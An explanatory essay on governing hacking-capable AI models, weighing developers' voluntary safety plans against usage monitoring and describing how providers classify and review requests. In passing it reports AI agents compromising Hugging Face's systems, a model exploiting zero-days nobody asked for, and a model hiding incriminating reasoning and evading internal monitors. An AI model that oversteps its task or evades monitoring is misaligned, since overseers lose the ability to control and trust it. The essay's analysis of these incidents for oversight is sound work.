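# Monitoring the use of AI models that can hack, compared with relying on developers' voluntary safety plans

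## AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, and who controls their use

Cyber-capable models are AI models that can do skilled hacking work, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The same model can help a company repair its own systems or help a criminal or hostile state break into someone else's. One way to limit the harm is to rely on safety plans, in which developers (the companies that train the models) publish the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Another is usage monitoring, the recording and analysis of what people and AI agents do with a model once they have access. The choice between them became pressing in 2026, when access to such models expanded from about fifty vetted organisations in April to the general public, with safeguards, in June.

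### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual use

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make the program do something its makers never intended, such as crash or hand over control of the machine it runs on. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit written for them. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, contained a flaw for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw. A specially made video could crash the program, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, judged that an attacker would struggle to do anything worse with it. The same model found a 27-year-old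 flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, and an N-day is a flaw that is public but that many users have not yet fixed by updating their software. N-days are dangerous because an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's testers found Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

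Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the most serious finding and several dozen others. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training requested an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

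The ability to find and exploit software flaws is called dual use because it serves both defence and attack, as work on the Firefox browser illustrates. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues had models try to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, R&D World (2026) reported. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for either task. Both abilities came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily keep one and remove the other. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but they concede that attackers could have the advantage first if developers release such models carelessly. In July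 2026 an FBI official said that the bureau had not yet seen criminals use these abilities at scale but that he expected they would, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*.

### How capable the models are

University researchers built ExploitGym, with contributions from several AI companies, from 898 flaws that the makers of widely used software have since repaired. The model receives the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw, and has to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code on the target. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that, with some of the targets' protections switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks within two hours and Mythos Preview on 157, about 17%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches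 GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The comparison is rough because models from different companies run with different tooling, but scores are clearly rising. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a related test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model might have met some of those flaws in training, so the company assembled 20 newer ones. While working on these, the model found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had asked it to find.

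The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, ran an independent test on a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10. Because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems. Astra has since gone somewhat further by breaking out of a hardened browser and taking over the underlying computer in OpenAI's own tests, though that is still different from beating a security team that is watching and responding.

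AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the test can no longer measure these models properly because they complete almost all of its longest tasks.

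### Who sees a request

Suppose that a hospital's security analyst uses a product from a security firm, and that the product runs on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models. A request then travels along this chain:

analyst → security firm's product → AI agent → AWS → the model

The analyst is the end user. The security firm is the business customer, which holds the contract. The AI agent is a model working in a loop with tools, and it may send hundreds of requests in response to one human instruction. AWS is the provider, the company that runs the model for customers, and Anthropic is the developer. The developer and provider are often the same company, as when a customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The government is not part of this chain.

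A dangerous request can come from an AI agent as well as from a person with bad intentions. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

| Party | When a provider hosts the model | When an open-weight model runs on the user's own machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End user | Their own requests and the answers | Everything |
| Business customer | What its users and agents send, if it keeps logs | Everything, if it owns the machine and keeps logs |
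| Cloud provider | The traffic it processes; the contract and the model determine how much it stores | Nothing |
| Developer | All traffic on its own service; on a cloud service, what the contract lets it receive | Nothing |
| Government | What another party reports or hands over | What investigators find on the machine or at the victim's end |

"Seeing" here mostly means that software processes the text and perhaps stores it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a system closed to Amazon's own operators, with exceptions for detecting abuse. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. A classifier is an automated system that sorts requests or answers into categories such as harmless and suspicious. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days.

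How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on the contract, which can change. With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never received them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that to use Fable 5, customers had to agree that AWS would send both to Anthropic, for 30 days' storage and possible human review. Customers on zero data retention, a contract term that bars the provider from keeping prompts or answers after processing a request, got an error message. In September, after talks with more than 100 corporate customers, Anthropic eased the rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A hospital sending the same kind of request through AWS could therefore have had different readers in May, July and October.

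Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so neither its developer nor a hosting company receives a copy of their prompts or the model's replies. In July, AISI estimated that these models trail the best hosted ones on hacking tasks by four to seven months.

### From restricted release to general release in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a programme for using Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Eleven launch partners joined, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. AWS offered the model on Bedrock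 to approved customers from the first day. R&D World reported that the project found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity zero-days across roughly 50 partners in its first month. Repair was slower, and at the April launch maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by Anthropic's own researchers.

*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) notes that within about ten days of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on far looser terms. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks.

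On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly creates no power to license models. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a developer may decline to hand over a model early but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. It does not require anyone to monitor what customers do with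 a model after release.

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that pass hacking-related requests to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to Glasswing partners, who had grown to roughly 200 by then, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported.

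Three days later, on June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, since every other model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The administration had in effect taken the model off the market for more than two weeks, although it had disclaimed any licensing of models at the start of the month.

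General release has since become normal. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model received this rating because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Ordinary users could not use it to write exploits. On October 6 Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into a larger programme, with three levels of access for security professionals who pass a check.

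### The argument for monitoring

Farrell complained in April that British oversight of these models rests entirely on developers' goodwill, and the American framework for early testing is also voluntary. Two obvious options for people who share that worry are binding law on what developers may release, which Farrell prefers, and monitoring what people do with the models. The most ambitious case for monitoring has five premises. It is reconstructed here from positions in the debate and is not any one author's wording.

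1. Voluntary safety plans do not ensure that developers act safely.
2. Human reviewers and automated systems can recognise dangerous use in usage records.
3. The cost of monitoring to access, privacy and liberty is acceptable.
4. Someone other than the developer can check the records.
5. Enough dangerous use passes through services that keep records.

Therefore usage monitoring can replace reliance on voluntary safety plans.

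Premise 4 is needed because the developer often holds the records itself. If nobody else can check them, the public still has to take the company's word, just as it does with voluntary safety plans. "Dangerous use" in premises 2 and 5 includes use by the developer's own staff and agents, sometimes months before any customer has access to the model. The word "replace" is essential to the conclusion. Someone who rejects one of the premises may still think monitoring is a useful addition to safety plans, but that is a weaker claim, and it means still relying partly on the developer's promises.

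## What developers promise in their safety plans, and how far the promises hold

The first premise in the case for monitoring is that voluntary safety plans do not ensure that developers act safely. People call several arrangements "voluntary", though these bind developers to very different degrees. A developer may write a plan that it can change whenever it likes, make a public pledge with other companies, agree to let a government test its models, or publish and follow a plan because the law requires it.

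### Degrees of voluntariness

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety plans in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such plans. Anthropic's plan, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached its fifth version of the year by July. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version with a list of what changed, but it can change the plan without a regulator's permission.

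A pledge made with other companies is harder to abandon quietly, but it usually can't be enforced. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety plans. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had done so and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is also a voluntary pledge. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in the White House's December statement). Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. The promises don't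 mention monitoring how customers use the models. Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

On December 3 the companies and the White House added dates. By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, there is also no common auditor or testing method, so two companies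 could both keep the promise and have very different audits.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examine their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had followed by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The executive order of that month called for a larger scheme, also voluntary, and officials finished designing it by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The White House dropped its plans to sign that draft because it worried about slowing American companies, and the final order allows 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order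 seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Such a test lets officials judge how well a model can hack without relying on the developer's account, but it does not give them the power to stop a release. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed withholding government contracts from companies whose models fail, CNA reported. Under that proposal, companies could still legally refuse the test, but refusing would be expensive. The June order lets officials help choose which partners receive a model early. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

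California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Before deploying a powerful new model, they must also report what they did to follow the plan, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill. A developer that breaks its plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

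In the EU, developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet the AI Act duties behind it. A developer can show that it meets those duties by signing, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety plan that satisfies set criteria. Both SB 53 and the code bind a developer more tightly than the White House Accord does because an authority can act on a breach, though the developer still writes most of the plan.

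### What the plans promise about hacking

OpenAI has made the most specific promises about hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model is rated "Critical", as Astra later was, if it can write working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a goal.

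OpenAI promises to have security controls while a model it rates High is still in development, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a stricter standard. An internal group advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards because they generally leave out how confident the company has to be that the safeguards work.

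OpenAI wrote a second plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. It divides hacking ability into three tiers, the upper two of which closely match High and Critical, and describes how the company assigns a model to a tier. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which measure stand-ins for the real ability. A good score does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold, and a poor one may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. It then weighs attempts by human experts and outside evaluators and makes an overall judgment.

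The two documents also define serious harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The plan written for the law covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A ransomware campaign that shut down a region's hospitals might well meet the second definition but not the first.

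Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. This is odd for the company that withheld Mythos Preview, a decision that does not seem to have followed from any threshold in the policy. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, which it described as a framework for complying with California's SB 53, with tiers for assessing what it calls cyber offense. It was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

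METR lists Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's plan, the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it is the only one of the twelve plans to cover all four dangers they looked for: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. They also found that it relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and that Meta's plan gives more detail about monitoring after release.

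None of the three companies has promised the public a specific amount of usage monitoring for hacking in the commitments described here. In its plan for the law, OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools it uses after release, but gives no figure for how much traffic they cover. Anthropic promises classifiers and threat intelligence only against chemical and biological misuse in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It does more in practice, sorting hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four groups and allowing, monitoring or blocking them depending on the group, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic could cut that programme back without breaking the policy.

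Splitting promises between two documents also affects what a regulator can enforce. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI names as its plan under SB 53, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Its promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as going beyond the law in places. California therefore looks unlikely to fine OpenAI for breaking the promise to halt. Anthropic likewise handles the legal requirements in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

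### How outside evaluators rate the plans

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve plans against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept, which for hacking could be an amount of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for firm wording such as "we will" than for loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

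Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last row of the table shows what a developer would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve plans.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
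| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The percentages are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. They drew it from industries with decades of experience and expected young companies to fall short of it. The ranking also depends on the method. They put Meta and Google DeepMind almost level at 21% and 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts published research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the plan of G42, an AI company that came third. Stelling and colleagues scored what each plan contains, so a careful developer with a thin plan would score badly, while one that breaks detailed promises would score well.

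No developer scored even 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate. Seven of the twelve plans contain nothing on internal audit. Most developers use phrases such as "as appropriate" for their biggest decisions, including whether to pause development, and it is unclear who has the final say. Several also measure their own risk against what competitors are doing. Outsiders would often have no definite standard for checking whether such a developer had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the plans are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

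Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company has since rewritten the policy and withdrawn its best-known commitment.

### Promises kept, changed and broken

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the strongest evidence that a voluntary plan can change what a developer does, because the company accepted delays and extra computing use while competing with other developers. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On August 18, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and was holding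 back its largest planned training run of that type. It had also widened the monitoring of its own models during training and testing, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is less clear. The framework requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI let some Astra training continue under the new security rules. A generous reading is that those rules were the specified safeguards, and that "cannot rule out" the Critical level is a weaker finding than "has reached" it. Under a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development first. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reported that the company considered the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the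 model two days later.

It is also hard to know how much the plan contributed to the pause, because the company gave a second reason, July's break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. The company plans to combine the new safeguards across training and release, which could strengthen the promises.

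Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company split its commitments into plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

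Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, a term that refers to the automation of AI research. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. A model that excelled only at breaking into computers would trigger neither promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

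The rewrite commits Anthropic to less restraint but more disclosure. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The company's oversight trust can also request one.

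In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses like this could let standards fall across the industry. Because the promises are conditional, each company can cite another's lapse and lower its own standards without breaking its word.

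The clearest broken promise comes from xAI. It had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them, according to Stelling and colleagues. They also found that xAI's draft plan included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August. Grok 4's scores on hacking tests were above those thresholds.

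Smaller lapses are easier to find where a company reports them itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log, in which it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and in the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The log also includes promises that Anthropic kept. The company had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These examples can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because companies choose which failures to disclose.

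### Whether the first premise holds

A safety plan describes what a developer intends to do, and the developer then interprets it. OpenAI decided for itself what "halt" meant for Astra, when its safeguards were sufficient, and how soon the model could be released. Competition makes lenient interpretations more attractive, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping an unconditional promise. Neither company defends voluntary plans as sufficient. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to show that their systems are safe, and whether they have succeeded. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory testing and independent evaluation of the largest models for risks including hacking. OpenAI asked in June for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder suggested that business interests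 probably play a part, since compulsory tests favour large, well-funded companies over smaller rivals. Even so, the fact that the main companies writing voluntary plans are asking for binding rules supports the view that voluntary plans are not enough.

Defenders of the plans can argue that a developer can change its rules much faster than a legislature can. OpenAI began to require monitoring for every use of Astra with tools on the day it decided that the model might be Critical. Binding national rules in the United States would have to come from Congress, which could take years and might then write outdated safeguards into law. Speed is a real advantage when hacking ability doubles within months. But Anthropic used the same freedom to withdraw its commitment to pause, so speed helps only if the developer wants to tighten its rules or outsiders can discourage it from loosening them. Published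 version histories help a little, because they let critics see what the developer has removed.

Safety plans also intrude less on privacy than monitoring does. OpenAI can find out whether its model can write exploits by running it on test systems, without reading a hospital analyst's prompts or exposing the data of anyone outside the company. These tests cannot identify customers who later misuse the model, which is the purpose of monitoring. But the developer can use the results to judge how dangerous misuse would be, and therefore how much monitoring is worth the loss of privacy.

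The most important reply is that a developer has no customers to monitor before release, when it can still withhold a model, restrict it or finish its safeguards. The developer's monitoring also cannot record what happens if someone steals a model's files and runs them on private machines, so the security controls promised in a safety plan have to prevent the theft. Monitoring therefore cannot do everything the plans are supposed to do, even if the first premise is true, though this does not show that developers will keep their promises.

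Finally, a voluntary plan can become enforceable once a law or contract refers to it. SB 53 already does this, and a government or large customer could write a developer's plan into a contract. The steps in the White House Accord might also later become law, according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Yet a fine of $1 million is small for companies as large as those SB 53 covers. The law may also discourage precise promises, because a developer that promises to pause at a defined threshold risks a penalty if it does not, while one that promises to "consider" pausing risks almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and they regard this as the accountability that plans are meant to provide. That requires someone other than the developer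 to set minimum requirements for the plans, as the EU code does to some extent.

The first premise is therefore true as worded. Voluntary plans sometimes lead developers to take costly precautions, but they do not ensure it, and outsiders cannot reliably predict which promises developers will keep when competition changes. This is a reason to want outside enforcement, but it supports monitoring only if monitoring does not also depend on developers' voluntary choices, and at present it mostly does. Developers decide how much of their customers' traffic to examine and what to do about suspicious use. Outside the plans they publish under SB 53 or the EU code, they can generally change those decisions as freely as the rest of their safety plans.

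## What usage monitoring records, and how an alert becomes a decision

Usage monitoring begins only once people or AI agents have access to a model, and it depends on records. A filter that blocks a request is a safeguard, but it is part of monitoring only if somebody stores the result. The second premise is that reviewers and automated systems can recognise dangerous use in those records. Whether they can depends partly on what providers record and partly on whether they look at related requests together.

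Testing before release differs from monitoring because testers write the prompts themselves, but the results can help a developer decide what to watch for. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's testers found that a feature that lets Claude operate a computer could help spammers, and the company built new detection methods before releasing it.

Training a model to refuse requests doesn't help the developer learn who is making them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts meant to trick it into helping with hacking, and it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may still find a prompt that works, but a monitor can detect the repeated attempts.

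An audit of a developer's paperwork checks whether the company followed its own procedures, and the company could pass without the auditor seeing any customer requests. Incident reporting starts after the harm, for example when a hospital tells the authorities that somebody has broken into its network. Monitoring is meant to give an earlier warning, and its records can also help investigators afterwards.

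### What the records contain

Account and payment data are the least intrusive records. OpenAI groups account information, billing records and usage statistics as "system data", which it treats separately from customers' prompts and answers. Such data might show that one person runs several accounts, or that a supposed security firm is not a real company, but they cannot show whether anybody is hacking.

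Volume and timing are somewhat more informative. Anthropic compares sudden spikes with normal account activity. A spike could mean that someone is using a customer's stolen login, or sending hundreds of variations of one prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. But defenders also produce spikes. When Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, the traffic would have looked much like an automated attack.

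Classifier labels record what a request was about, such as writing an exploit, and how serious it seemed. A provider can keep the labels without the text, and Anthropic has kept scores for flagged chats years longer than the chats themselves. Labels can show that an account keeps returning to hacking, but they lose most of the detail. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a "click farm" that cheats advertisers, and a score for each click would not show which.

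Full prompts and answers can reveal the target, the user's stated purpose, and whether the model helped. They can also expose sensitive information to whoever reads them, for example a hospital's source code, patient data and security problems.

Logs of an AI agent's actions are the most direct record of an attack. The commands, tools and network connections in a log show whether the agent tried to exploit a flaw on somebody's machine, whereas a prompt might show only that a user asked about the flaw. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, with classifiers that check both the model's reasoning and its actions. The company built this system to catch the model exceeding its authority, but the same records could reveal a customer's misuse.

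The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its commands. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Commands are harder to disguise because they have to work, but a user can copy finished code out of the conversation and run it elsewhere, where the provider has no record of what happens.

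Evidence from outside the service fills some of that gap. Much of it comes from victims, security companies or public websites, so collecting it is not necessarily more intrusive than reading prompts. Anthropic compares its records with industry reports and open code repositories, and it watches hacker forums and social media. Outside evidence can confirm that an attack took place, which a conversation alone usually cannot, but it often comes late. A provider that deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days may have no records left to match with a break-in that the victim discovers in the third month.

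### From a request to a decision

The documented process at Anthropic and OpenAI has roughly this shape, although a request can leave it at any stage:

live check → log → analysis across requests → human review → response

The live check happens while the user waits. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for a particular kind of harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two categories that the company blocked by default. "Prohibited use" covered work with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covered work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Security professionals could apply to have this second block lifted.

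The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 add two milder categories, low-risk dual use and benign use. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools could already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin", because a classifier that allowed everything near the boundary would also allow some dangerous requests. Benign use includes ordinary defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw or analysing logs, which the classifiers should allow.

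The live check can do more than block requests. If a classifier suspects that a user is trying to create malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt to steer the model's answer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it explained that users get a notice if the model's safeguards pass their request to the weaker model. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring systems take in more context for those users, so an account's history can change how the live check treats its next request.

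The provider then stores some record of the exchange. By default, OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers with zero data retention can keep prompts and answers out of these logs, but OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules.

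Analysis across requests is harder because there is too much text for any team of people to read. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way to condense this text. A model first summarizes each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. Another pass combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on that user's activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support it. Anthropic first used the method to monitor Claude's operation of computers, and by August 2025 it was also using it to look for harmful hacking.

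Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Those are good results, but they cover only the individual summaries. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the combined reports are harder to assess because they contain more abstract inferences, and Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for them. Anthropic was also checking its own system, on a model that is now two years old. The system did flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention.

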